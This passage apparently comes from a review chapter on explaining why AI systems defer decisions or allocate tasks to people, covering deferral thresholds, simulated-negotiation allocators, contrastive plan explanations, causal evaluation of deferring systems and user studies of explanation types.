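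The common methods compare a confidence score with a threshold, but developers choose this threshold for reasons that have little to do with any single case. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Too Much of the Same* that developers set it to reach a target coverage, the percentage of cases that the model handles alone. At a coverage of 90%, about a tenth of the cases go to people. An expert who asks "why me?" might then deserve the answer "because your department agreed to take 10% of the cases; at 5%, I would have kept this one." A search that varies only the features of the case cannot produce this answer. Such a search would also miss that the cautious agent would have kept the rescue decision if its threshold had been 4.0. For a fire brigade that can adjust the threshold, doing so is the easiest change to make.

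The allocation can also depend on the person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a system that adjusts how many cases it keeps according to the human expert's competence and the cost of asking. An accurate contrastive explanation might then be "If you were better at cases like this, I would have passed it to you." People may dislike reading this, but they would have good reason to want to know it.

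### Recent work on deferral, and whether anyone tried it on people

Researchers have tested how people respond when an AI defers to them, but without explaining the deferral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. For the medical conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions made the correct treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. A third version withheld these wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without any AI. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood the AI might defer whether or not it had predicted that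 the patient had the condition, so they should not have taken a deferral as evidence either way.

Handing over a case without giving a reason therefore has an effect of its own. A reason might have helped, but the researchers had none to give in this experiment. They chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the known diagnoses, not by applying a rule to the patients' features, so a search could not have found which changes to those features would have reversed the allocation.

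Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants each classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred. When most of the images belonged to one class, participants became less accurate on that class, possibly because they had expected a more even mix. If so, a general statement about which cases the model tends to defer might help more than a contrastive explanation for each image. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of 1,050 explanations to train models to abstain when they cannot explain a prediction well. The explanations were of predictions, not of the choice to abstain.

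Among systems built on language models, the closest to an explained allocation is Topaz, a router that assigns the subtasks of a project to different models. Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, designed it to score each model on how well its skills match a subtask and how much it costs. A language model then turns the recorded scores into an explanation for developers. The weights depend on q, how much quality matters for the subtask, and c, how sensitive the user is to cost. Leaving aside a small correction for extreme settings, a model whose match is better by m but whose cost is higher by k wins as long as

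q × (1 − c) × m > c × (1 − q) × k.

Topaz could therefore calculate exactly when it would have chosen a different model. With invented values of q = 0.4, m = 0.1 and k = 0.5, it would choose the stronger model if c were below 0.12. The explanation could then be "If your cost sensitivity had been below 0.12, I would have used the stronger model." The explanations that Okamoto and colleagues print instead give reasons for the choices. They cover three settings of c side by side, so a developer can see some of the assignments change. The evidence for Topaz is a case study of a customer support system, not an experiment with developers.

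Whether such a contrast is useful depends on the inputs to the handover rule. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service agent in which a language model reads the conversation, but a fixed rule decides whether to hand over to a person, using counters for clarifications and requests for a person. A breadth-first search over those counters would give an exact contrast that is easy to put into words. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model hands over to a stronger one when it estimates, from signals of its own uncertainty, that its chance of success is too low. This rule also has a threshold, but "If I had been more confident, I would have continued" does not explain what was difficult about the task.

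A language model could also describe what would have changed its choice. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) studies such explanations, in which the model writes a modified input that is supposed to lead it to a different output. The explanation may be false, but the developer can easily check it by giving the model the modified input and seeing whether it still hands the task over. Ideally, the developer would do this several times, since a language model may not respond the same way twice.

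## Answering a team member who proposes a different division of tasks

Someone who thinks they got too much work usually has another division of tasks in mind and wants to know why the agent didn't choose it, rather than what would have changed the allocation. If they propose that division, the agent has to explain what is wrong with it. *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) presents an AI task allocator that gives teams of people this kind of explanation.

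Like some explanations of team formation and multi-robot plans, the answer is a consequence-based contrast, but it describes how a negotiation would end rather than how well the work would go. The allocator does none of the tasks itself, so the method would work for a team of a person and a robot only if developers gave the robot its own costs and decided which offers it should refuse.

### People, tasks and costs

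There are n people and m tasks, and each task goes to exactly one person, so the number of possible divisions is nᵐ. Each person i has a cost Cᵢ(t) for each task t, which reflects both how well they can do it and how much they would like to avoid it. If they can't do it at all, the cost is infinite. The cost of a whole division o to person i is the sum

Cᵢ(o) = Σ Cᵢ(t), taken over the tasks that o gives to person i.

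A sum like this leaves out interactions between tasks, such as the time someone saves by doing two related tasks in a row. A further cost measures the whole team's performance under each division, and the allocator tries to keep this cost low.

The allocator knows all these costs. People know their own, but have only a rough and possibly mistaken idea of their colleagues' costs and the team's performance, so a division that is reasonable given the true costs can look unreasonable to a team member. Zahedi and colleagues treat people as selfish within limits, in that everybody wants less work, but somebody has to do each task and nobody wants the team to fall apart.

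### The simulated negotiation

The team could simply negotiate. Zahedi and colleagues object that this takes time, puts a heavy mental load on people and requires them to keep telling each other their costs. Their allocator simulates the negotiation instead, by these rules:

1. The allocator makes the first offer. After that, each person has a turn in a fixed order, and then it is the allocator's turn again.
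2. Whoever has the turn offers the division that is cheapest for them among those that nobody has offered yet. (The allocator offers the one that is best for the team's performance.)
3. Everyone else accepts or rejects the offer. Person i accepts division o if Cᵢ(o) ≤ Cᵢ(o\*), where o\* is the division on which they expect the negotiation to settle.
4. If everyone accepts, the negotiation is over. A single rejection passes the turn to the next party.

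Every extra round also multiplies the costs by a factor, since a slow agreement is worse than a quick one.

The third rule requires people to know where the negotiation will settle, which depends on which offers the others will accept. The allocator resolves this apparent circularity with backward induction, a standard technique in game theory. It lists the offers that would follow if people kept rejecting everything, and starts with the last one, which everyone accepts because there is nothing left to wait for. One step earlier, each party accepts the offer if waiting for the last one would not lower its cost. The allocator works back in this way to the first offer. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that at no point in the negotiation could anyone lower their own cost by choosing differently while the others stuck to their choices. This rules out empty threats, such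 as a threat to reject everything when rejecting would hurt the person who made it.

The allocator then proposes the resulting division to the real team. By the researchers' definition, everyone expects any offer after this division to be worse for them, and at least one other party would have rejected each offer before it. The first condition keeps people from holding out for something better. The second explains why nobody gets their favourite division, which usually gives all the tasks to their colleagues.

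### A worked challenge

Zahedi and colleagues illustrate the method with two people, numbered 0 and 1, and five research projects. They write each division as five digits, one per project, with each digit showing who does that project. In 01001, for example, person 1 does projects 2 and 5, and person 0 does the rest.

The allocator proposes 01001. Person 1 believes project 5 is about as much work as the other four together, and asks "why not 00001?", which would leave person 1 with only that project. The allocator replays the negotiation with 00001 as the opening offer. Somebody rejects it, so the allocator offers 00011. That fails too, and person 0 offers 01011, which everyone then has to accept.

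The costs come from the first version of the paper, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), where a cost is the time someone needs for a project. The rows of that table are labelled 1 and 2, while the people are 0 and 1. The offers make most sense if the first row belongs to person 0, whose costs for projects 1 to 4 are then 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.077. Person 1's costs for projects 2, 4 and 5 are 0.7, 0.49 and 0.13. Adding them up, without the factor for delay, gives:

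| Division | Who offers it | Cost to person 0 | Cost to person 1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01001 | Allocator | 0.777 | 0.83 | Person 1 challenges it |
| 00001 | Person 1 | 1.277 | 0.13 | Rejected |
| 00011 | Allocator | 1.2 | 0.62 | Rejected |
| 01011 | Person 0 | 0.7 | 1.32 | Accepted |

(On these costs, project 5 is quick for person 1, so the belief behind the challenge fits the story better than the numbers.)

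Person 0 has good reason to reject 00001 and 00011, because both have a much higher cost than the original 0.777. The researchers assume that people consider only divisions that move a single task, so person 0 doesn't propose handing over every task. Of the single-task changes, handing over project 2 lowers person 0's cost the most.

Person 1 asked for one project and ends up with three. The allocator's reply is that 01011 costs person 1 more than 01001 did. This would be true whatever the costs were, since 01011 contains both original projects and project 4. The costs matter for the intermediate steps, where person 1 has to believe that person 0 would reject the first two offers.

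### What the allocator can guarantee

Zahedi and colleagues claim that the allocator can answer every challenge in this way. If it proposed o and person i challenges it, a replay with the true costs always ends in some division ô with

Cᵢ(ô) ≥ Cᵢ(o).

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a replay ended in a division that had a lower cost for the challenger and that everyone else accepted. The allocator works with the same true costs, so it would have found this division and proposed it instead of o. It proposed o, so no such division exists. The researchers call the explanation a certificate because it comes out of the same calculation as the allocation.

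Because of the "≥", the challenger may end up exactly as well off as before, so the guarantee is only that a challenge would not help them, not that it would make things worse.

The published proof is only a sketch, and it leaves two gaps because the replay isn't quite the same negotiation as the original. The first is the order of turns. In the example, the order is allocator, person 0, person 1, so person 0 would have been next after a rejection of 01001, but the replay lets the challenger go first, which can be an advantage in bargaining. The second is that the allocator can offer any division in the replay, even though it found the original division by assuming that people consider only some of them. Both gaps may be easy to close, but a developer should check them before promising users that an answer always exists.

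The guarantee also depends on assumptions about people. Zahedi and colleagues assume that people may suspect the allocator of honest mistakes but not of deliberate unfairness, and they leave out deception, misuse and irrational behaviour.

### Misjudged colleagues and larger teams

In the model, people who challenge a division that they can't improve on usually do so because they underestimate their colleagues' costs. If person 1 thinks that project 2 would take person 0 hardly any time, person 1 expects person 0 to accept 00001. Someone who overestimates their colleagues' costs expects them to reject any extra work, and so sees no point in asking.

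Zahedi and colleagues tested this in simulations with the five projects. They added random errors to what each person believed about the other's costs and counted the offers in the replay. They expected larger errors to produce longer explanations, but this happened only when all the errors were underestimates. Overestimates prevented some challenges, which counted as explanations of length zero and cancelled out the increase. The longest replay had 8 offers, out of a possible 31. Even without errors the average was about 1, because people who consider only a few divisions can still miss why theirs would fail.

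That restriction to single-task changes also makes the method practical for larger teams. With n people and m tasks, a person has at most m × (n − 1) divisions to consider instead of nᵐ. For ten nurses and twenty shifts, this reduces 10²⁰ divisions to 180. The simulations were much smaller, though, with 32 possible divisions for the two researchers and 256 in a second set-up with four people and four tasks.

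The results on length were less encouraging in the second set-up. Explanations became shorter as people knew the costs of more of their colleagues, but even for those who knew all of them, explanations averaged roughly 26 offers, about a tenth of the maximum of 256. Zahedi and colleagues rightly say that a large allocation problem need not mean a long explanation, but few people would read 26 hypothetical offers to find out why they were given a particular task.

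The restriction also rules out swaps. "I'll take project 4 if you take project 2" moves two tasks at once, so in the model, a person would not think of it. In a real team, swaps are probably among the most common counter-proposals, and among the most reasonable, because the person offering one isn't just asking for less work.

### What students thought of the answers

Zahedi and colleagues tried the allocator in three imaginary scenarios. In the first, participants played a sous-chef who shares three tasks with a more efficient chef. In the second, they played a senior student who divides five tasks of a class project with a less experienced student. These two scenarios involved 38 students. In the third, 40 graduate students imagined writing a paper with a colleague and dividing three tasks, which were the introduction, the literature review and the main contribution.

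Participants saw the allocator's division and either called it fair or picked one of two or three alternatives, each moving one task. The division seemed fair to 84.2% of participants in the kitchen scenario, 86.4% in the class project and 55% in the paper-writing scenario. The researchers acknowledge that "fair" here means acceptable to the person asked, not fair by a formal definition. Participants didn't judge divisions made by any other method, such as splitting the work equally, so we can't conclude from these figures that simulating a negotiation makes a division seem fairer.

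In the paper-writing scenario, the allocator gave participants the introduction and the main contribution, and gave their colleague the literature review. Participants knew how much work each task would be for them, but had only general guidance about how much it would be for their colleague. According to the first version of the paper, most of the 22 who accepted the division had overestimated how much work the literature review would be for the colleague, as the model predicts. A couple thought the division was fair because they had about half the total work. Of the 18 who objected, 15 wanted to hand over the introduction, which was the best challenge available to them according to the model.

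Those who objected in the first two scenarios rated three explanations from 1 to 5. One simply stated that others would not accept their proposal and that it would not ensure good performance. The researchers call this one "vacuous". A "verbose" one listed the colleague's cost and the team's performance for every possible division. The third was the replayed negotiation. The average ratings appear in a short conference version, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2023):

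| Scenario | Rating | Vacuous | Verbose | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Understandable | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Kitchen | Convincing | 2.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Class project | Understandable | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Class project | Convincing | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the replay was the most convincing explanation in both scenarios, and that the replay and the vacuous explanation were the most understandable. The averages only partly support this. In the kitchen scenario, the replay was only as convincing as the full list of costs, and in the class project it was the hardest of the three to understand.

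The samples are also very small. Most participants had accepted the division, so the shares correspond to six objectors in the kitchen and five in the class project. The statistical test covers 27 ratings, nine for each explanation. The three explanations differed significantly in how convincing they were (p = 0.001), but the low scores of the vacuous explanation could account for the entire difference. They did not differ significantly in how understandable they were (p = 0.96). A further test counted them as equally understandable if they differed by less than 1.5 points, a generous margin on a five-point scale.

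In the paper-writing scenario, the 18 objectors saw only the replay. Most found it understandable and moderately convincing. Six found it slightly convincing or not convincing, and most of these had not understood the cost calculations at each step. Some thought the allocator had ignored the paper's quality, although the explanation included it. Others suggested breaking down the calculations or adding a description in words.

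So people seem to want a reason rather than a bare refusal, and a replay provides one. It is still unclear whether a replay does this better than a plain list of everyone's costs. The allocator was right by design in every scenario, so the studies can't show whether a replay helps people notice when an allocator is wrong.

### Revealing a colleague's costs

A list of everyone's costs has the drawback that everyone can see it. In their 2020 abstract, Zahedi and colleagues wrote that their explanations give "minimum information" about other people's costs. They kept this claim in a later revision but dropped it from the 2024 abstract.

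The replay reveals fewer totals than the full list, but they can still expose individual costs, because each total is the sum of a person's costs for their projects. Suppose that after one challenge, person 1 sees person 0's totals in the three replayed divisions, which are 1.277, 1.2 and 0.7. The first two divisions differ only in project 4, so that project must cost person 0 0.077. The last two differ only in project 2, so that one must cost 0.5. The remaining 0.7 is the combined cost of projects 1 and 3, and a second challenge could reveal their separate costs.

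These costs can be sensitive because they include what people dislike and what they can't do. For example, a colleague with a bad back may have told the allocator about it without wanting the whole team to know.

The replay doesn't need the numbers. When Zahedi and colleagues put their example into words, they report only who would offer what, which offers would fail, and that the challenger would end up with a higher cost than before. Person 1 would learn that the first two offers would fail, but not by how much. In a larger team, where one rejection is enough for an offer to fail, the allocator wouldn't have to name the person who rejected it. The participants who had trouble with the cost calculations might have preferred this version. However, the team member would have to take more on trust, and the low ratings of the vacuous explanation suggest that people notice when they are asked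 to do that. No study has compared the replay with and without numbers.

### Wrong costs and imaginary refusals

If the allocator has the wrong costs, the replay repeats the mistake. Suppose it greatly overestimates how long project 2 would take person 0. It will then give project 2 to person 1, and when person 1 objects, it will predict that person 0 would refuse the project, when in fact person 0 would not. The explanation accurately describes the allocator's reasoning but is wrong about the team. Person 1 would struggle to notice the error because they can check only their own costs.

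Zahedi and colleagues reply that the method still works if the allocator doesn't know all the costs. People would then respond to the proposal and its explanation by stating preferences they hadn't mentioned before. This use of the system is sensible, but Zahedi and colleagues leave it to future work, and it changes what the explanation is for. If people are invited to correct the replay, it has to show them the costs it relies on, which makes the privacy problem worse. People would presumably also learn that reporting high costs gets them less work, and nothing in the model prevents them from exaggerating.

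The other difficulty is that the negotiation never happened. Nobody asked person 0 about 00001, so person 0 did not reject it, and might be happy to take project 2 as a favour or because person 1 helped out last month. In the replay, the parties also cannot return to a rejected offer, so 01001 is no longer available once person 1 has challenged it. In a real team, person 1 could respond to 01011 by saying "then let's keep the first plan", and the challenge would have taken only a few minutes.

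The researchers argue for simulating negotiations because real ones are slow and tiring. That is a good reason not to negotiate every division from the beginning, but a weaker one once somebody has made a specific proposal that affects only one colleague. The allocator could then ask person 0 whether they accept the proposal. If person 0 declines, person 1 gets a better answer than any simulation could give, and if person 0 agrees, this shows that one of the allocator's costs was wrong.

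## Showing what a different allocation would have led to

A replayed negotiation shows a team member which offers would fail, but not how well the work would have gone under the division they proposed. If a planner made the allocation, it can work this out by adding the proposal as a requirement, solving the problem again and comparing the two solutions. This doesn't work when the proposal is that a person should have made a decision, because the planner can't calculate what the person would have decided.

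### Solving the problem again

Let q(g) be the quality of an allocation g, such as how quickly the team would finish. The planner first finds the best allocation, g\*. A question such as "Why isn't Tom delivering this pallet?" implies a constraint, in this case that Tom delivers it. The planner then finds g′, the best allocation that meets the constraint, and the explanation reports

Δ = q(g\*) − q(g′)

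together with the assignments that changed. This is a consequence-based contrast. If the planner always finds the best allocation, Δ can't be negative, because the second search covers only some of the allocations that the first one covered.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) develops the method for plans of all kinds. One example involves two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both pallets and the work takes 20 minutes. A user asks why Jerry unloads the second pallet near the end rather than between minutes 11 and 13. The software forbids Jerry to unload it at any other time. In the new plan, Tom delivers that pallet and the work takes 23.5 minutes, so the user asked about timing but got an answer about the allocation. If the constraint instead requires Jerry to unload the pallet in those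 two minutes, no plan exists, so the answer depends on how the software translates the question into a constraint.

For large problems, planners often return a plan that works without proving that it is the best. Δ can then be negative, which means the user has found an improvement. Krarup and colleagues therefore treat explanation as a negotiation, in which the user adds constraints until some plan is satisfactory. Their method does not prevent a planner from meeting a requirement in a useless way, for example by having Tom pick up a pallet and put it straight back.

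Answering each question requires another round of planning. In tests with randomly generated questions, the median extra planning time was below four seconds for each problem, although one question added almost two minutes.

The researchers showed plans to 15 people, who asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. Most often, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan included a certain action at all. These questions don't name an alternative, but the planner can answer them by finding the best plan without that action.

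### How much else may change

A proposal fixes one assignment and leaves the planner free to rearrange the others. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, limit this by having the planner maximise

α × q(g) − β × (number of changes from g\*),

where α and β are weights that the developer chooses. They want few changes because a long list of differences would frustrate users, and because the alternative should resemble the original allocation.

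However, the weights affect how costly the proposal appears. Suppose three people each get one of three tasks, and the planner maximises the sum of their suitability scores, shown here in brackets. Ada asks why she didn't get task 2:

| Allocation | Ada | Ben | Cas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Task 1 (6) | Task 2 (9) | Task 3 (8) | 23 |
| Ada gets task 2, fewest changes | Task 2 (7) | Task 1 (3) | Task 3 (8) | 18 |
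| Ada gets task 2, highest quality | Task 2 (7) | Task 3 (7) | Task 1 (7) | 21 |

Ada's proposal loses the team 5 points if she just swaps with Ben, but only 2 if all three people move. An explanation based on the swap is shorter, but it makes the loss look more than twice as large as it needs to be. When the two answers differ this much, the planner should probably give both.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested their explanations with more than 240 people on four types of problem. After reading the explanations, participants were more satisfied with the original solution and less inclined to complain. They also preferred these explanations to condition-based contrasts. But the solutions were optimal by design. If the planner had worked from wrong information about people's preferences, an explanation that made those people less inclined to complain would have done harm.

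### Explaining how teams were formed

*Building Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Agent Team Formation* (Georgara, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Sierra, 2022) applies the method to algorithms that form teams and assign them to tasks. In its running example, a professor divides 20 students into five teams of four, one for each semester project. The algorithm looks for teams with complementary skills, diverse personalities and an interest in their project.

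The professor can choose from 13 question templates. Six are about who does which task and seven are about who works with whom. A question about something in the allocation becomes a veto, and a question about something missing from it becomes a requirement. Some questions need several new allocations:

| Question | Constraint | New allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Why is student 15 on the pathfinder project? | Forbid this assignment | 1 |
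| Why is student 15 not on the chess project? | Require this assignment | 1 |
| Why is student 3 on the chess project while student 14 is not? | Forbid the one, or require the other | 2 |
| Why is this team of four on the chess project? | Forbid one member's assignment at a time | 4 |
| Why did these four students become a team? | Separate one pair at a time | 6 |

The algorithm itself stays as it is. It already consults a function u that rates how well a team suits a task, and Georgara and colleagues replace this function with

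ũ = ψ × u,

where ψ is 0 if the team and task violate the constraint and 1 otherwise. If the quality of an allocation is the product of all its ratings, a single violation reduces it to 0, so the algorithm avoids violations. (If the quality is a sum, the penalty is a large negative number instead.) When no allocation can meet the constraint, every allocation has a quality of 0, so a developer would have to check that the new one really does meet it.

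Suppose the professor asks why student 15 is on the pathfinder project, where a team builds software agents to explore simulated planets. In the new allocation, student 15 joins the energy project and four other students also move. The professor then gets three views of the difference:

- The individual view covers the student in the question, who would be less skilled at the energy project.
- The local view covers the teams. Two of the five would be much less skilled, by up to 98.9%, one would be less compatible, and two would stay the same.
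- The global view covers the whole class, which would be 99.98% less skilled, 53.62% less diverse in personality and 7.37% less satisfied.

A student may care only about the individual view, while the global view suits the professor, who has to answer for the whole class. But the global figure for skill is misleading. It is probably so extreme because the global view multiplies the teams' ratings together, which compounds two large losses. If all five teams had started out equally skilled, their average skill would have fallen by only about 40%.

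Georgara and colleagues generated 20 artificial problems with ten tasks each and asked one question of each type about every solution. They scored the explanations with a readability formula based on sentence length and the share of complex words. For 36 of the 39 combinations of question type and view, the average text was at or below the reading level of a final-year high school student. However, no participants read the explanations, and the formula does not detect misleading phrases such as "99.98% less skilled".

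They also measured the percentage of people, tasks and attributes for which the explanation could show that the alternative was worse. The global view scored at least 67.5%, and the local view usually scored under 50%, mainly because many teams didn't change. A higher percentage means a stronger case for the original allocation. The explanations are designed to list the differences that favour that allocation, so if student 15 would have enjoyed the energy project more, the professor might never find out.

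### Finding errors in plans for several robots

Human operators often have to approve a plan before a group of robots sets out. In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) present explanations that either justify such a plan or help the operator correct it. They assume that the planner finds the best plan for the problem as specified, but that the specification may contain mistakes, such as the wrong speed for a vehicle.

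A plan S consists of an allocation of tasks to robots, a schedule and a set of routes. The operator proposes a different allocation by asking questions of the form "Why is this robot not assigned to that task?" The planner then works out a schedule and routes for the proposal, producing an alternative plan, S′. The definition of a contrastive explanation covers two cases. If S′ is impossible, the explanation gives the cause: a robot lacks an ability that the task requires, the tasks would happen in the wrong order, or there is no valid route. If S′ is possible, the explanation gives reasons why S is at least as good. The definition doesn't allow for S′ being better, since S is the best plan for the problem as specified. An operator who is sure that S′ is better should therefore look for a mistake in the specification.

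Moving one task can change dozens of timings in the schedule. CE-MRS therefore compares the total duration, the time each task takes and the time each robot needs for its tasks, and reports only differences of more than 10%. It reports every change in the allocation, together with what the task requires and what the robots can do. The comparison accounts for motion planning through travel times, and if a task would take much longer, the explanation adds the robots' speeds as a possible reason. Schneider and colleagues set the 10% threshold by simulating questions at various thresholds. However, a fixed percentage does not account for urgency, so CE-MRS would leave out an 8% delay in reaching a victim.

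In one of their search-and-rescue examples, the operator suggests giving task D1 to a dump truck instead of an ambulance. The explanation is that both vehicles can do it, but the plan would take 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and that the truck drives at 4 metres per second and the ambulance at 40. An operator who knows the vehicles can see whether these speeds are right. The explanation's percentages are less reliable. It gives the increase in total time as 32%, but the actual increase is 39%. The lower figure seems to come from dividing the difference by the average of the two times. By the same formula, the "154% more time" given for D1 would mean that the task takes nearly eight times as long.

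Schneider and colleagues compared their CE-MRS explanations with the tables that the method of Zehtabi and colleagues produces. They had 22 participants each evaluate six plans in person. Participants were significantly better at finding and correcting errors with CE-MRS, and the robot teams performed better as a result, but the participants' final judgements of whether a plan was correct were no better.

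The comparison was also somewhat unequal. Zehtabi and colleagues assume that every proposal is feasible, so when the specification contained a wrong ability or task requirement, their method only reported that the proposal could not run. When a speed was wrong, their table gave the extra minutes but not the speeds. The study therefore supports showing operators the planner's inputs more than it supports the way CE-MRS selects and words its facts. The planner in this study divided tasks only among robots, whose abilities and speeds it could look up.

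### When the alternative is that a person decides

A firefighting agent that keeps a decision can't look up what its supervisor would have done. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe this problem with potential outcomes, a standard concept in statistics. Each case i has two of them:

- Yᵢ(person) is the outcome if the person decides.
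- Yᵢ(agent) is the outcome if the agent decides.

The effect of giving the case to the person is Yᵢ(person) − Yᵢ(agent). Only one party decides, so we can usually observe only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Suppose the cautious agent, with its threshold of 3.5, has allocated 200 decisions, and a panel of experienced officers later judges which decisions were right. (The numbers are invented.)

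| Decisions | Right if the agent decides | Right if the supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 above the threshold, which the agent passed on | 75 | 80 |
| 100 below the threshold, which the agent kept | 90 | Unknown |

We know the 75 because the agent can still calculate what it would have decided in the cases it passed on, and the panel can judge those decisions too. Compared with that figure, passing the cases on produced five more right decisions. If the panel judged results instead of decisions, even the 75 would be unknown, since nobody can observe whether a victim would have survived a rescue that never took place.

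The remaining cell, how many of the kept decisions the supervisor would have got right, can't be calculated from the agent's records. The supervisor's 80 can't be compared directly with the agent's 90, because the 80 comes from more sensitive decisions, which may well be harder. The supervisor might have got 98 of the kept decisions right, or only 70, and the records would be the same. More data would not help, because the agent never passes on a decision with a low score. Overrides leave a few records of the supervisor making such decisions, but supervisors take decisions back when something seems wrong, so these cases are unlikely to be typical.

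### Replacing the missing record

The most reliable solution is to allocate some cases at random. The agent could pass the supervisor one in ten of the decisions it would normally keep, and the panel could compare the supervisor's record on them with the agent's. Palomba and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard for estimating average effects. The usual assumption that who decides one case doesn't affect the outcome of another could fail here, because extra decisions take up a supervisor's time and attention. A fire brigade might also refuse to allocate rescue decisions at random, although passing some of the agent's decisions to a supervisor only gives people more control.

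An average may not apply to the case the supervisor is asking about. In chest X-ray data, Palomba and colleagues found that passing cases to a human expert raised accuracy by up to 26 percentage points for male patients, but that the improvement for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant.

Without randomising, the agent can compare cases just above its threshold with cases just below it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that the average results of both the person and the agent change smoothly around the threshold, so that any jump there must come from the change of decision-maker. Researchers can find evidence against this assumption but can't prove it. The estimate also holds only at the threshold, so the supervisor would learn about decisions with a score of 3.5 but not about those with a score of 1. Palomba and colleagues used this method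 on four real data sets, and most of their estimates were not statistically significant, possibly because the test sets were small.

There may be hardly anything to compare for rescue decisions, because the score for a distant victim jumps from 2.01 to 3.97 within a minute when the temperature passes the safety limit. Unless the building cools down later, no decision about a distant victim has a score near 3.5.

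A simulation can show how the fire would develop if firefighters went in or stayed outside, but this requires an accurate model of the fire. The simulation does not show which option the supervisor would have chosen, so the agent also needs a model of the supervisor.

Such a model could learn from the decisions the supervisor did make. It would have to assume that the supervisor handles less sensitive decisions the same way as more sensitive ones, and the agent's records contain no data to test this assumption.

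A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single number, as Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show for a related problem. Their system narrows the possible answers down to a short list and requires the person to choose from it. They want to know how often someone who was right without the system would have been wrong with it, but have data only on people working alone. In an invented set of 100 cases, suppose that

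- in 4 cases, the person was right alone, but the list would have left out the right answer;
- in 15 cases, the person was wrong alone, but the list would have included the right answer.

The researchers first assume that removing wrong answers never makes a person who was right choose wrongly. Under this assumption, the system does harm in exactly 4% of cases. Nobody can check it, because checking it would mean comparing two choices by the same person in the same case. An experiment can test a weaker assumption, that removing wrong answers doesn't lower people's chance of being right. Under that assumption, the system could do harm in 4% to 19% of cases, because new mistakes in up to 15% of cases could be offset by improvements in as many others.

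A similar assumption for the firefighting example would be that the supervisor does at least as well on less sensitive decisions as on more sensitive ones. The supervisor would then have got between 80 and 100 of the decisions the agent kept right, compared with the agent's 90. Passing them on could therefore have led to anything from ten more mistakes to ten fewer. Even this range could be wrong if supervisors pay less attention to decisions that seem routine.

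### What the agent can honestly tell the supervisor

With a record like this, an agent that kept a decision should not claim that the supervisor would have done worse. It could instead say:

> "I get about 90 out of 100 decisions like this right. I have no record of you making them, so I can't tell whether you would do better."

The admission matters because the supervisor may use the explanation to decide whether to override the agent. A confident prediction would make the allocation look better tested than it is. A supervisor who believed it would also have no reason to take such decisions back, so the agent could remain without any record of how they would have gone.

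The agent doesn't always have to predict what the supervisor would do. The firefighting agents that listed the possible consequences of each option didn't. A supervisor who objects to an allocation during a fire can also tell the agent what they would have decided. The agent can then treat that choice as a constraint, as a planner does with a proposed assignment, and forecast its consequences. It should ask for the supervisor's choice before revealing its own, which could sway them.

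## Effects on understanding

A supervisor can understand an agent's allocations in three senses, and researchers don't always say which one they measured. The supervisor may feel informed, which a questionnaire can record. They may be able to predict whether the agent will keep the next decision or hand it over. Or they may have learned enough from the agent to make better decisions later without it.

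People can feel that they understand an AI's allocations without being able to predict or evaluate them. Someone who reads that a cautious agent handed over a rescue because of the high temperature may feel well informed and still guess the next allocation wrong. Even a person who predicts every handover has learned the agent's threshold but not whether it is a good one. Many experiments also count correct answers while the AI is helping, which is weak evidence of understanding because people can get the right answer by copying a good suggestion.

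### Ratings of seven types of explanation

An early large comparison measured understanding mostly by how informed people felt. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) gave 286 people multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, such as what a character would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and seven of the eight groups also got an explanation, with a different type for each group. One group saw a relevance score for every feature of the scenario, which is a local explanation like the firefighting bar chart. Another read the second most likely answer and how the scenario would have to change for the agent to choose it, which amounts to a condition-based contrast.

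Afterwards the participants rated 30 statements from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 30 to 210:

| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| What would have led to the second-likeliest answer | 177 |
| Three similar past cases | 172 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Relevance scores for all features | 167 |
| Percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| A small decision tree | 164 |
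| None | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

People rated the condition-based contrast highest, and it was the only type of explanation they rated significantly higher than no explanation. They rated the probabilities significantly lower than every other type. No other differences between types were significant, including the one between the condition-based contrast and the relevance scores.

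The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly or how long they took. Silva and colleagues nevertheless write that explainability improves performance, because people who rated the explanations higher also got slightly more answers right (a correlation of 0.15). But doing well could easily have led people to rate the explanations higher, since they saw the correct answer and their running score after every question.

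The ratings are also a doubtful measure of understanding. Participants rated the statement "I would be able to repeat the steps that the agent took", but they never had to repeat the steps. The instructions said that a different agent answered each question, so participants had no single agent to get to know. The group without explanations averaged 158, well above the midpoint of 120, even though most of the statements are about explanations.

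### Predicting a robot's next judgement

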